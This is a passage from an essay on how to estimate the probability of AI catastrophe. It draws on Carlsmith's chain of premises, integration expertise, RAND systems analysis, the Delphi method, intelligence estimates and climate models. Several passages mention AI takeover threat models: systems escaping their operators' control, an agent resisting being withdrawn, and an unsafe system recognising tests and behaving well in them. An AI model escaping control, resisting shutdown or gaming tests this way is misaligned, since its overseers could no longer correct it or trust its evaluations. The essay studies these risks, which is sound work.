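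The objection is also weaker than it was in 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saying that many problems remained before AI could behave like an actual scientist. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Moll and Imas also point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

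A more recent version accepts that AI systems act autonomously. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that autonomous, goal-driven behaviour is not the same as intelligence, since plants and insects have it too. He describes intelligence as general-purpose and usually well adapted to its environment, and thinks AI laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead. This is a technical claim from an economist, so by Ballantyne's standard it deserves less weight than Acemoglu's views on growth.

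The objection also affects two premises in opposite directions. Acemoglu thinks current models obviously do things that conflict with human objectives, which supports the third premise, that safe AI is hard to build. But a poorly adapted intelligence seems less likely to take control of the world and keep it. If the third premise rises from 40% to 60% and the fifth falls from 40% to 20%, the total falls from 5.1% to 3.9%. A defender of the higher figure could reply that no single system has to be good at everything. Carlsmith notes that many AI systems, competing and cooperating with one another, could together leave people without power.

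### Several objectors at once

In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' lower estimates of the risk. He had doubts about their record on long-term questions, their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and his own estimate already took into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower.

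He also saw that he could not ignore the superforecasters' numbers. If higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him less worried. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose his estimate was 5%, and he thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would be less worried than he was. Suppose also that he would have moved to 7% if they had been more worried. After seeing their lower numbers, he should then move to 4.5%, because 80% of 4.5% plus 20% of 7% is 5%. If he had considered both results equally likely, he should move to 3%. He thinks he would have expected the lower numbers, which supports a small change.

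Carlsmith's point about the written arguments is less convincing. He says himself that much depends on how heavily to weigh each consideration, and that successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighing. A forecaster can weigh the evidence well and explain it badly, so an unpersuasive review may still contain a good estimate.

He also became somewhat more sceptical of his own view because market prices and academic economists' views seemed to imply a lower probability of extreme growth from AI than he had estimated. A partial update seems right, since Jones shows that slow growth and high risk are compatible.

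Forecasters have been reluctant to change their minds about growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) discusses the 2022 tournament, where participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5% during the debate, while the AI experts' stayed at 25%. Asterisk attributes this reluctance to weak arguments on both sides, which leave people close to their starting beliefs. If so, Carlsmith's estimate also depends heavily on his starting beliefs, and he has more reason to give weight to other people's.

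Objectors who are expert on only one part of the question should still get weight on that part. An economist's ignorance of alignment is a reason to ignore their view on alignment, but not on economics. Suppose six specialists each think the premise in their own field is half as likely as Carlsmith does. Giving each specialist a fifth of the weight on that premise, and Carlsmith the rest, lowers each premise's probability by only a tenth, but the total falls from 5.1% to 2.7%. Giving each half the weight lowers the total to 0.9%. Dismissing all six can therefore cause a large error in the total, even if each dismissal seems to matter little.

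People can also defer to the superforecasters on only some premises. Using the superforecasters' figures for the first three premises and Carlsmith's for the others gives a total of 10%, while doing the reverse gives 0.1%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those before the *Challenger* disaster, when NASA dismissed the concerns of the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues. The engineers had no large statistical trials, and they were worried about a small part of the shuttle, the seals in its booster rockets. But one failed seal was enough to destroy the shuttle. Likewise, a specialist who shows that one of Carlsmith's premises is almost certainly false can nearly rule out that route to catastrophe. An estimator can decide how much weight each specialist deserves on each premise before asking for any numbers, so that the answers don't influence whom the estimator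 believes.

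## Combining knowledge from several disciplines as a skill

No specialist's training covers matching an objection to the right premise, deciding how far to trust the objector, or noticing what else has to change. Some researchers who study collaboration between disciplines think this work takes its own kind of expertise. They call it integration expertise, meaning skill in identifying, connecting and reconciling contributions from different disciplines. If they are right, an integrative generalist like Carlsmith could have relevant expertise without being the best-informed person on any of his six premises.

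### What integration experts do

Bammer (2020), who has campaigned to make integration a discipline, says that expertise in integration includes the ability to identify which disciplines and affected groups have something to contribute, combine their contributions into a fuller understanding of the problem, and support action on it. In the case of illegal drug use, pharmacologists know what the drugs do, epidemiologists know how many people take them, and criminologists know how much theft results. Drug users and police officers know things that none of these researchers do. Some of these people see drug use as a crime, some see it as a brain disorder, and some blame the law. Someone has to find out where these accounts conflict before anyone can combine them.

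Hoffmann, Deutsch and colleagues (2022), in *Integrate the integrators! A call for establishing academic careers for integration experts*, define integration experts as academics who lead, manage, assess or advise on this work, ideally throughout a project. They list nine roles, including translator, mediator, facilitator and evaluator. The list draws on earlier research, their own experience and a 2019 workshop with 47 participants, which was open to anyone interested in the subject. This makes it good evidence of how people in these jobs see their work, but weaker evidence of how well they do it.

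### Applying the skill to AI risk

An integrator who wanted to estimate the probability of an AI takeover would first choose which disciplines to include. Complex problems have no natural boundaries, so the choice is partly arbitrary. If the integrator left out computer security, for example, the panel might include nobody who knows how hard it is to contain a hostile program.

The next job is to find words that the chosen specialists use in different senses. An engineer, an economist and a political scientist might understand three common terms like this:

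| Term | Engineer | Economist | Political scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | An AI system pursues the goals its designers intended | A worker's incentives match the employer's interests | Two states take the same side |
| Capability | What a system can do in a test | What a firm can profitably use the system for | What a state can do with its forces and resources |
| Takeover | An AI system escapes its operators' control | One company buys another | A group seizes control of a government |

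Suppose the engineer gives a takeover a 30% chance, meaning that an AI system escapes its operators, and the political scientist gives it 2%, meaning that an AI system seizes a government. Their average, 16%, is not an estimate of either event. If a system has to escape before it can seize a government, the two answers are compatible, and together they imply that an escaped system has about a 7% chance of seizing one.

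Agreeing on definitions doesn't remove every conflict. *Incommensurability, plain difference and communication in interdisciplinary research* (2019) points out that scientists can understand each other very well and still agree to disagree. An economist may think of AI as a product that its owner will withdraw if it loses money, while an engineer thinks of an agent that would resist being withdrawn. Each may give a sensible estimate for the AI they have in mind. But multiplying the economist's probability that firms deploy AI by the engineer's probability that it seeks power gives a result that applies to neither kind of AI.

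The specialists then need a common framework, such as a chain of premises, a set of scenarios or a Bayesian network. The choice of framework can determine who takes part. In a project on restoring salmon stocks in the Baltic Sea, fisheries scientists wanted to combine everyone's knowledge in a Bayesian network. The economists saw little scientific value in this, because it would not test or improve an economic model in a way that other economists would recognise. They contributed only after publishing their own results using more traditional methods. An economist on an AI panel might have similar doubts about filling in a network's probability tables.

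Disciplines also differ in what convinces them, which makes it difficult to assign uncertainty. Systems biologists, who build mathematical models of living cells, tend to trust a model that predicts well. The molecular biologists who supply their data are more likely to ask whether the data were good enough to build the model. A safety researcher might treat deception by an AI system in a laboratory as strong evidence about future systems, while a political scientist might want to see it happen in ordinary use. If both say they are "fairly confident", someone combining their views has to find out what each would count as evidence before turning the phrase into a probability.

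Finally, the integrator has to notice questions that no discipline covers. The team that launched *Challenger* did not know how the booster seals behaved in the cold, and underestimated how much this mattered. With AI, one such question is how people would regain control of an institution that AI systems already run. Engineers study how to shut down a system, and political scientists study how people remove governments. Neither group has any cases of this kind to study, and each could easily assume that the other has the answer.

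### Leading the process and getting the answer right

Hoffmann and colleagues describe Wings, a research programme on water and sanitation systems that don't depend on conventional networks. Its two leaders brought together engineers, psychologists, geographers and others to work out how the programme's actions could lead to its long-term goals. Between meetings, the leaders looked for gaps and connections in what the disciplines had contributed. They learned that a very mixed team can become too uncomfortable to work productively, and that people who have trusted one another for years can become too comfortable. These lessons would be useful to anyone running a panel on AI risk, but even a well-led panel with the ideal mix of members could still arrive at a bad estimate.

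Researchers who study integration often have a different aim from people who estimate probabilities. *Conceptualising transdisciplinary integration as a multidimensional interactive process* (Pohl, Klein and colleagues, 2021) describes integration as open-ended learning in which participants connect previously unconnected ideas. Consensus is only one possible result. By this standard, a panel on AI catastrophe could succeed even if half its members ended with a probability of 1% and the other half with 20%. If a skilled mediator then persuaded everyone to accept 10%, their compromise would not be evidence that 10% was right.

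Someone who reads widely and never holds a meeting might still produce an accurate estimate of, for example, the probability of AI catastrophe. td-net, a Swiss network for research that crosses disciplines, excludes a method from its toolbox if one person or a machine combines the knowledge without seriously considering participants' feedback. It says such methods are interesting and relevant, but the toolbox is for producing knowledge jointly. *Transdisciplinary integration* (2021) accepts that a project leader or a small group can sometimes combine the knowledge, as long as the participants agree. That arrangement may suit a probability estimate, since somebody has to check that the numbers are consistent with each other.

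### How much an integrator needs to know

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that integration experts need not be able to do research in every field they combine. They need interactional expertise, which Collins and Evans describe as fluency in a field's language, and referred expertise, which is research experience in one field that helps a person understand work in another. They also need the right distance from the topic. One workshop participant said that people who know nothing about it will fail, while those who are too close to it know what they want and are not open enough. Many people who estimate AI risk are close to the topic in this sense, because they were worried about it before they began.

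But fluency may not be enough. Many systems biologists trained as engineers and rely on molecular biologists for experiments. In one case, the modellers wanted a measurement that would have taken about six months, and the biologists couldn't tell whether the model would justify the effort. Modellers also sometimes ask for cells that lack a particular enzyme when cells can't grow without it. One collaboration failed because the experimenter never understood what the modeller wanted, although they had tried hard to communicate.

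Such problems arise because a field's methods, equipment, standards and unwritten know-how depend on one another. An outsider can learn the vocabulary without learning which requests are reasonable. For example, someone combining several fields might ask an alignment researcher how likely a training method is to work on a system far more capable than any person, without realising that the researcher's experiments provide little evidence about this.

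Some difficulties would remain even if the integrator knew every field thoroughly. Ecologists usually experiment on small areas, while economists often model whole regions or countries, and there is no simple, reliable way to scale up the ecologists' results. Research on AI has a similar problem. A laboratory test may cover one system for a few hours, but Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns many systems acting around the world, perhaps for years. Knowing both machine learning and international politics does not give the integrator a method for extrapolating from such a test to behavior on that scale.

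In *Collaboration, Interdisciplinarity, and the Epistemology of Contemporary Science* (2016), the philosopher of science Hanne Andersen gives a more precise account of what integrators need. Building on her work with Susann Wagenknecht about how members of research teams depend on one another, she describes "interlocking expertise", which is enough understanding of another field's main concepts to connect its contributions to one's own. How much is enough depends on how closely the contributions have to fit. Specialists need much more of it to produce a single probability than to write separate chapters of a book.

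Because this understanding is simplified, people who rely on it must defer to full experts on the details. Andersen regards the researcher who has mastered every relevant field, and so never has to defer, as a myth. Even such a researcher would have to connect concepts that different disciplines developed for different purposes.

Deferring is hardest when the experts disagree. Andersen says that judging whether a collaborator is competent in a field takes at least as much competence in that field. In practice, scientists also judge colleagues from other disciplines by how well they explain their work and respond to questions. But Yampolskiy and LeCun can both explain their views on AI risk, so an integrator could not use this test to decide which of them to believe. Ballantyne's "right of way" has the same weakness. It is more realistic to understand why the experts disagree and how the other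 premises would change if each expert were right. The integrator can then include both possibilities in the estimate without deciding between them.

### Evidence that people can learn the skill

Some courses teach people to combine knowledge from several disciplines (integration). Hoffmann, Hofmann and Salomon (2025), in *Making integration visible and encouraging it*, describe a workshop for a Swiss energy research programme, with coaching in small groups and a session on how to make integration fail. To find out whether such courses work, someone would have to compare the later work of people who took one with that of similar people who didn't.

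Teaching of this skill is also at an early stage. *Towards a theory of change to institutionalise integration experts and expertise* (2023), a plan for Germany and Switzerland, set targets for universities to offer lectures and seminars on integration across departments by 2025 and to have established study programmes by 2032.

Hoffmann and colleagues think that repeated practice can turn a collection of other abilities into real expertise in combining disciplines. This is plausible if projects are similar enough for lessons to carry over, but in systems biology they often aren't. One graduate student who had come from telecommunications engineering couldn't use a colleague's approach because his data came from cells in a steady state, while hers changed over time. Someone who has successfully combined disciplines on water policy may likewise have to start almost from scratch on AI.

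*A conceptual framework for knowledge integration in cross-disciplinary collaborations* (Punjabi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reviews 97 works and describes several ways to measure this skill. The transdisciplinary orientation scale assesses people's values, attitudes, thinking skills and behaviour, and studies have linked it to how well teams' products integrate different disciplines. The written products protocol rates the documents themselves. These results suggest that people differ in ways that matter to collaboration. But a report can connect many disciplines well and still give a probability that is ten times too high.

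Punjabi and colleagues also find that existing frameworks for integration are fragmented and tied to particular disciplines, and that relatively few can be used to evaluate both the process and its outcomes. Practical advice is also scattered, with one group of researchers finding 64 English-language toolkits for this kind of work, 16 of them no longer maintained. There is no agreed set of methods that an integrator could learn and an outsider could use to assess the integrator's skill.

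Universities give the skill little formal recognition. Hoffmann and colleagues report that integration experts struggle to get permanent posts, partly because there are no adequate criteria for assessing them, and one workshop participant called the career "academic suicide". People can have the skill without this recognition. *Not all who integrate are academics* describes people who combine expertise from different domains on the Oosterweel Link, a large urban development project in Antwerp, without working at a university. But journalists or policymakers looking for someone to combine specialists' views on AI have no reliable credential to go by.

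### Whether integration is a skill or only a role

A deeper objection is that, without criteria for telling good integration from bad, "integration expert" is only a job title, like "chair of the meeting", and holding it is no sign of expertise. Weather forecasters differ because anyone can check their probabilities against the weather. One workshop participant came close to conceding the objection by saying that taking on many roles at once "itself is a role".

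Hoffmann and colleagues reply to a similar complaint, that integrators merely provide a service to the real researchers. They argue that integrators do creative research when they link theories, build shared frameworks and develop new methods, and that integrators must understand the disciplines to see which connections are possible. This is a good answer to the charge that integration is only administration, but it does not fully answer the objection about standards, because a new framework can be creative and wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that better criteria are needed, and want funders to use them to evaluate projects.

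Andersen agrees that combining disciplines makes the criteria of success less clear, but she offers a possible standard, which is joint review by a group with a similar range of expertise to the team that did the work. She says that reviewers from different fields who work separately may struggle to recognise what the combination has gained, and that an editor who merges their reviews would need as much interlocking expertise as the whole team. Studies of panels that assess research proposals suggest that joint review is feasible if members interact enough and discuss their different standards openly, though it takes a lot of work.

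Such a panel could check whether an integrator had made definite mistakes, such as using "takeover" in two senses, multiplying unconditional probabilities or leaving out a relevant discipline, but it could not confirm that the probability of AI catastrophe is 5%. People may well differ in how reliably they avoid such mistakes. Someone could test this by planting mistakes in a set of specialists' answers and seeing whether experienced integrators find more of them than ordinary specialists do. If the integrators did, they would have a measurable skill that improves estimates of AI risk. They could still give the wrong probability if the specialists' answers were wrong, or if the estimate depended on one of the gaps that no discipline covers.

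## Systems analysis at RAND and all-source intelligence analysis

Since the 1940s, governments have employed two professions to combine specialists' knowledge into a single judgment. Systems analysts recommend a choice, such as where to base bombers. All-source intelligence analysts judge what is happening abroad and what will happen next. Both work on questions that mix technology, economics and politics, often with poor evidence.

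### How systems analysis works

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, developed systems analysis for the US Air Force after the Second World War. Wartime analysts had studied how to use existing equipment, such as how to protect a convoy with a given number of destroyers. RAND's analysts had to compare weapons that were still years away, for wars that nobody had fought. Quade and Boucher (1968), in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, divide the work into five elements:

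1. The objective is what the decision-maker wants to achieve, with some way to measure success.
2. The alternatives are the possible ways to achieve it, and they need not resemble one another. Shelters, anti-aircraft defences and the threat of retaliation are all ways to protect civilians from air attack.
3. The costs are whatever the decision-maker gives up by choosing an alternative.
4. The model is a simplified picture of the situation that predicts each alternative's costs and effects. It can be a set of equations, a computer program or a war game.
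5. The criterion is the rule for ranking the alternatives.

Analysts then do a sensitivity analysis, varying the uncertain assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. They often go back to revise the objective or invent better alternatives.

Choosing the objective can be the hardest part of a systems analysis. A man who has decided to buy a washing machine can compare prices and capacities. If he has decided only to raise his family's standard of living, he has to compare a car, a piano and a trip to Europe, and his main problem is working out what the family wants.

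According to Quade and Boucher's book, no one is an expert on broad military problems in the way that people are experts on navigation. There is no established theory from which to deduce advice on these problems, so the advice has to come from studying the particular case.

### The bomber-basing study

The best-known example began in 1951, when Air Force planners asked RAND about basing. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined which system of bases would give US bombers the most striking power between 1956 and 1961. The existing plan was to keep about 1,600 medium bombers mostly in the United States and move them to overseas bases once war began. The bombers could reach targets 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling, but the Soviet industrial heartland was at least 3,300 miles from the bases in the United States.

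The study examined four distances, each of which requires a different kind of knowledge.

| Distance from the base | Knowledge needed | What it favours on its own |
|---|---|---|
| To the targets | Aircraft design and costs | Bases as close to the Soviet Union as possible |
| To good entry points through enemy defences | Air defence and geography | Approaches from several sides, including the south |
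| To the source of supplies | Logistics and construction | Bases in the United States |
| To the enemy's own bombers | Bomb damage, radar and intelligence on Soviet forces | Bases in the United States, well inside the radar network |

An aircraft engineer had good reason to want forward bases. Using tankers instead to extend the bombers' reach to 5,200 miles made the system ten times as expensive. Overseas bases also allowed more frequent attacks. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered an estimate that a force overseas might mount over two and a half times as many strikes in a given period. But forward bases were easy to attack, because most were within 100 miles of the sea and warning times were too short to get the bombers away.

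Wohlstetter and colleagues compared four complete systems: bases close to the Soviet Union, bases at an intermediate distance, bases in the United States with refuelling in the air, and bases in the United States with refuelling on the ground overseas. The last was the best. Its bombers would land overseas only to refuel, staying two or three hours at the stops nearest the enemy. Refuelling in the air cost 3.2 times as much for the same destruction of targets, before counting the damage from Soviet attacks on bases.

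Combining the parts of the analysis also showed that intermediate bases, an obvious compromise, did worst of all. They were far enough away to need expensive refuelling but close enough to be vulnerable. Splitting the difference between two specialists can therefore produce a worse answer than either specialist's.

The sensitivity analysis strengthened the recommendation. If the Soviet Union used 30 atomic bombs against the bombers' bases, the forward system cost more than refuelling on the ground but less than refuelling in the air. With 120 bombs, it cost about as much as refuelling in the air. The larger attack affected the ground-refuelling system much less, so the Air Force could choose that system without knowing exactly how many bombs the Soviet Union had.

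The bombers' home bases also needed better protection. An attack could destroy 75–85% of the medium bombers in the United States if it came as a surprise, but fewer than 20% if crews had enough warning to fly them away. RAND's follow-up, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), recommended about fifty measures, costing around 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. The measures fell into groups, none of which was enough on its own. Faster take-offs, for example, help only if radar gives the crews some warning.

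No war tested these results. The study is still good evidence that people can skillfully combine specialist knowledge, because readers can follow how the parts fit together and see why considering any one of them alone would mislead. The study did not need an estimate of the chance of nuclear war, so it is not evidence that the same people could have made one.

### What systems analysis leaves out

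Critics objected that analysts neglected whatever they could not measure. In 1966, the House Armed Services Committee complained of a decision-maker who "knows the price of everything and the value of nothing". An Air Force colonel argued that scientific methods could not handle the acts of will that determine how people fight wars.

Analysts replied that judgment was part of their method. Charles Hitch, who brought RAND's approach to the Defense Department, said that nothing in systems analysis required anyone to ignore military judgment. Quade and Boucher add that an explicit analysis lets other people examine and change its assumptions, which is difficult with an intuitive decision. They accept that analysis is always incomplete, that measures of success are approximate, and that there is no satisfactory way to predict the future.

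The reply is fair, but numbers can still distract from what matters. For example, someone might judge a missile defence by how many warheads it would destroy and overlook that building it could alarm the enemy into attacking early. The book also describes the statistics used to measure progress in Vietnam, such as body counts, as more or less unsatisfactory.

Analysts also overlooked things that were easy to measure. For years, those who studied bombers concentrated on speed, altitude and enemy fighters, and ignored the chance that the bombers would be destroyed on the ground. RAND also left this out when it compared bombers with missiles in 1952, and nobody at the briefings objected.

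Other mistakes arose when one specialist used another's work. In one study of future bombers, the number of engines had an unexpectedly large effect on survival. The designers had specified only the total thrust, the artist had drawn however many engines looked right, and the people who gathered the data had counted the engines in the drawings. Each person had done a reasonable job, but nobody had checked what the number meant. An economist who uses an AI researcher's probability could misread it in the same way.

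### Expert prediction and the Delphi method

In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959), the RAND mathematician Olaf Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argue that inexact sciences, which include most social sciences, can systematically use expert judgment to make predictions when theory is insufficient. They reason that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in exact sciences but not in inexact ones. The astronomical laws that explain the last eclipse also predict the next one, but an experienced observer of politics may predict well without being able to state a law, or even to list all the reasons for the prediction.

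This makes it important to know whose predictions to trust. Their example is a doctor who hands out bread pills and promises that patients will recover "in due time". The doctor is usually right, because most patients recover anyway. An expert must therefore predict better than an ordinary person, and preferably better than someone with some general knowledge of the subject. The probabilities experts give should also match how often they are right, so that about 70% of the statements they give a 70% probability turn out to be true.

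Someone who has predicted every year that AI will not cause human extinction has a perfect record, but that record is like the doctor's. Quade points out that scoring experts requires a set of similar questions. Weather and medicine provide such questions, but it is hard to identify an expert on the accuracy of a missile that nobody has built.

Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey also developed the Delphi method for combining several experts' judgments. As Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes it in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, experts answer a questionnaire separately and then see a summary of the group's answers. Anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half can defend or revise it. The organisers pass on the arguments without names and repeat the process, usually for four rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to a senior colleague or defending a position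 because they have taken it in public.

In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final ones from 167 to 360.

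Quade suspects that some of this convergence means little, because people without strong views move towards the middle, while some who have a good argument for an extreme answer abandon that answer too easily. Later critics added that laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable from experts', and that vague questions made the results ambiguous. Dalkey and Brown, in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, report distinct advantages for Delphi in RAND's experiments. But researchers can check answers to such questions by looking them up or waiting for the outcome, and they can't do either for the probability of AI catastrophe.

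### How intelligence analysts reach a joint estimate

An all-source analyst combines reports from different collectors, such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages, human informants and newspapers. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes a briefing about a photograph of a new airfield. It is close to a fact that the airfield exists and has a runway 10,000 feet long. The claim that it is "almost certainly" military is a judgment about something the photograph doesn't directly show, and the claim that the country might extend it for long-range bombers is a judgment about what the country's leaders will decide. An intercepted order for bomber fuel would help with this last judgment, but an informant and an official who both mention such an order may have heard the same rumour. Part of the analyst's job is to notice such connections between sources.

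A US National Intelligence Estimate combines the views of many agencies. Typically, a senior intelligence officer first agrees on the key questions with the agencies, and one or more analysts write a draft. Agency representatives then review the draft line by line, and their directors approve the final text. An agency that disagrees can record its dissent in a footnote or a separate passage. Recording dissent is more informative than averaging the agencies' views, because readers can see which judgment an agency rejects and why.

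Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for these estimates from 1952 to 1967, found that analysts could agree on an estimate's wording while disagreeing about the odds. A 1951 estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about 65%, but his colleagues had understood anything from 20% to 80%. He proposed fixed meanings for a few terms, such as about 93% for "almost certain", 75% for "probable" and 30% for "probably not".

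His colleagues did not adopt the scheme, and vague language continued to cause misunderstandings. Before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, a military review put the chance of success at about 30%. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy only that the plan had a "fair chance", which he took as encouraging. Later National Intelligence Estimates included a key that matched words to ranges of probability.

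### Competing hypotheses and the Iraq estimate

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from looking mainly for evidence that supports their first idea. Analysts list the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark which evidence is consistent with which explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. A high temperature, for example, is consistent with many illnesses, so it hardly helps a doctor choose between them. Similarly, good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence that an AI system is safe if an unsafe system would recognise the test and behave well too.

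The evidence that the method helps is weak, though it is sensible in theory. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem with known probabilities. The analysts who had learned the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

The most notorious National Intelligence Estimate is the one on Iraq from October 2002, which the agencies completed in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

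The agencies had recorded some dissent. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were probably for rockets, not for enriching uranium, and they were right. Their department still agreed, because of other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the State Department's intelligence bureau did not agree. No agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

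Analysts had come to assume that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s, so they interpreted missing evidence as a sign of concealment. But inspectors would also find no weapons if there were none. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from a single defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story.

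In its 2004 investigation, the Senate Intelligence Committee also criticised "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. If the first judgment has an 80% chance of being true and the second has an 80% chance given the first, the chance that both are true is 64%, but analysts who treat the first as a fact will report 80%.

Coordination between agencies protects against one agency's peculiar mistake, but not against a mistake that all of them share.

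### How accurate strategic forecasts are

One famous failure does not show how accurate intelligence analysts usually are. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) notes that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. Canada is an exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government unit had made over about six years. The unit's analysts covered the Middle East and Africa (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*).

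The forecasts included probabilities. An example in Policy Options gives a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries will decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

Mandel and Barnes measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration, which Helmer and Rescher called accuracy, is how closely probabilities match frequencies. Discrimination is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

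The Canadian analysts did very well on both measures, and senior analysts had better discrimination than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Given how well they could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't, their probabilities should have been closer to 0 or 1.

A larger study suggests that the questions were not simply easy. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts and again found very good calibration and discrimination, as well as underconfidence. The analysts were as skilful in their most authoritative judgments as in the rest. But only 2,013 of the forecasts used words that the researchers could translate into probabilities, so the results don't cover the other 44%.

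These studies are the best evidence here that people can judge composite questions accurately. Whether a country will start a war depends on its army, its economy and its politics, and the analysts did not need a separate specialist's probability for each. But the unit's hundreds of forecasts were about familiar kinds of events, mostly over short periods, so we cannot infer from its success how well the same analysts would forecast an unprecedented event decades away.

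### Feedback, a bounded question, a client and review

The probability of an unprecedented event can sometimes be estimated. Quade and Boucher's book describes how, in the First World War, Allied officers in France were waiting for a shell from a German long-range gun to land without exploding, so that they could study it. They asked Leonard Ayres, the US Army's chief statistician, how long that would take. No such shell had ever failed to explode. Ayres learned that each shell had two fuses from separate factories, and that the officers knew how often the same fuses failed in other shells. He assumed that the two would fail independently, squared the failure rate and told the officers that they would never get an unexploded shell, which turned out to be correct.

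Ayres had records for the parts and a good reason to think they were independent. For AI catastrophe, useful records exist for some parts, such as how often AI systems evade safeguards in tests, but none exist for how governments respond to AI systems that are trying to take power. The parts are also not independent. Feedback can therefore improve the estimates for some parts without showing whether anyone combines them well.

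A question with fixed limits is easier to organize. The basing study specified the aircraft, the years and the kind of target. Carlsmith likewise set a deadline of 2070 and a threshold of $1 trillion in damage. These limits make his premises clearer but don't provide the missing evidence.

RAND also had a client with a decision to make. The 1956 report advised the United States on how best to spend whatever budget it chose, and deliberately didn't say how many bombers it needed. A government could ask for similar advice about AI. If one safeguard halves the risk of catastrophe and another at the same price cuts it by a quarter, the first is better whether the risk is 1% or 20%. But the government would still need an estimate of the risk to decide whether the safeguard was worth its price. Having a client can also distort the analysis, since analysts may quietly drop options they know senior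 officials dislike.

Review is the condition that people working on AI risk could most easily improve. The Air Force set up a committee to examine the basing study, and intelligence agencies have to approve an estimate or say where they disagree. Carlsmith's reviewers did not have to reach a joint answer. A standing panel could publish a joint answer and say which premise each dissent concerns. To avoid the mistake made over Iraq, the panel would also need members whose job is to question the premises everyone agrees on.

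## Climate models that join physics and economics

RAND's basing study combined several disciplines to settle one decision. Climate economists have combined them in models that anyone can rerun with different numbers. These are called integrated assessment models, and their equations link industrial activity to changes in the atmosphere and those changes back to the economy. The most widely used is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version.

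### How DICE works

DICE is a loop. Output produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and a higher temperature lowers output. In simplified form, the world's output is:

output = technology × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7 × (1 − damage) × (1 − cost of cutting emissions)

In 2020, cutting all emissions would have cost 11% of output, but cutting half would have cost only about 1.8%, because the cheapest cuts come first. Emissions from industry depend on output and on the share that people cut:

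emissions = output × emissions per dollar × (1 − share cut)

Each doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3 °C:

eventual warming = 3 °C × log₂(carbon dioxide now ÷ carbon dioxide before industry)

An increase of one half therefore leads to about 1.8 °C. Other equations cover land clearing, other gases and the time the oceans take to warm. The last link turns warming into lost output:

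damage = 0.00347 × warming²

This gives a loss of 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 7% at 4.5 °C, which goes back into the first equation.

DICE then searches for the path of saving and emissions cuts that maximizes people's total well-being over centuries. An extra dollar counts for less when people are richer, and the well-being of later generations counts for slightly less than that of earlier ones. Together these determine the discount rate, which is how much less a loss counts for each year it lies in the future.

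### How the discount rate changes the carbon price

Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today causes $1,000 of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of 5%, that damage is worth $7.60 today, because 1.05 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 132. At 1%, it is worth $370. A real tonne does damage over many years, some of them soon, so the discount rate has a smaller but still large effect on its total cost.

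Economists call this total the social cost of carbon. It matters for policy because people should cut emissions whenever doing so costs less than the damage, and a carbon price equal to the damage gives them a reason to do it. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), a working paper with the same title, gives both figures under different assumptions, in 2019 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Assumption | Social cost of carbon, 2020 | Recommended carbon price, 2060 |
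|---|---|---|
| Standard version | $53 | $148 |
| Discount rate of 5% | $33 | $92 |
| Discount rate of 3% | $87 | $184 |
| Discount rate of 1% | $429 | $431 |
| Standard discounting, about three times the damage | $132 | $330 |

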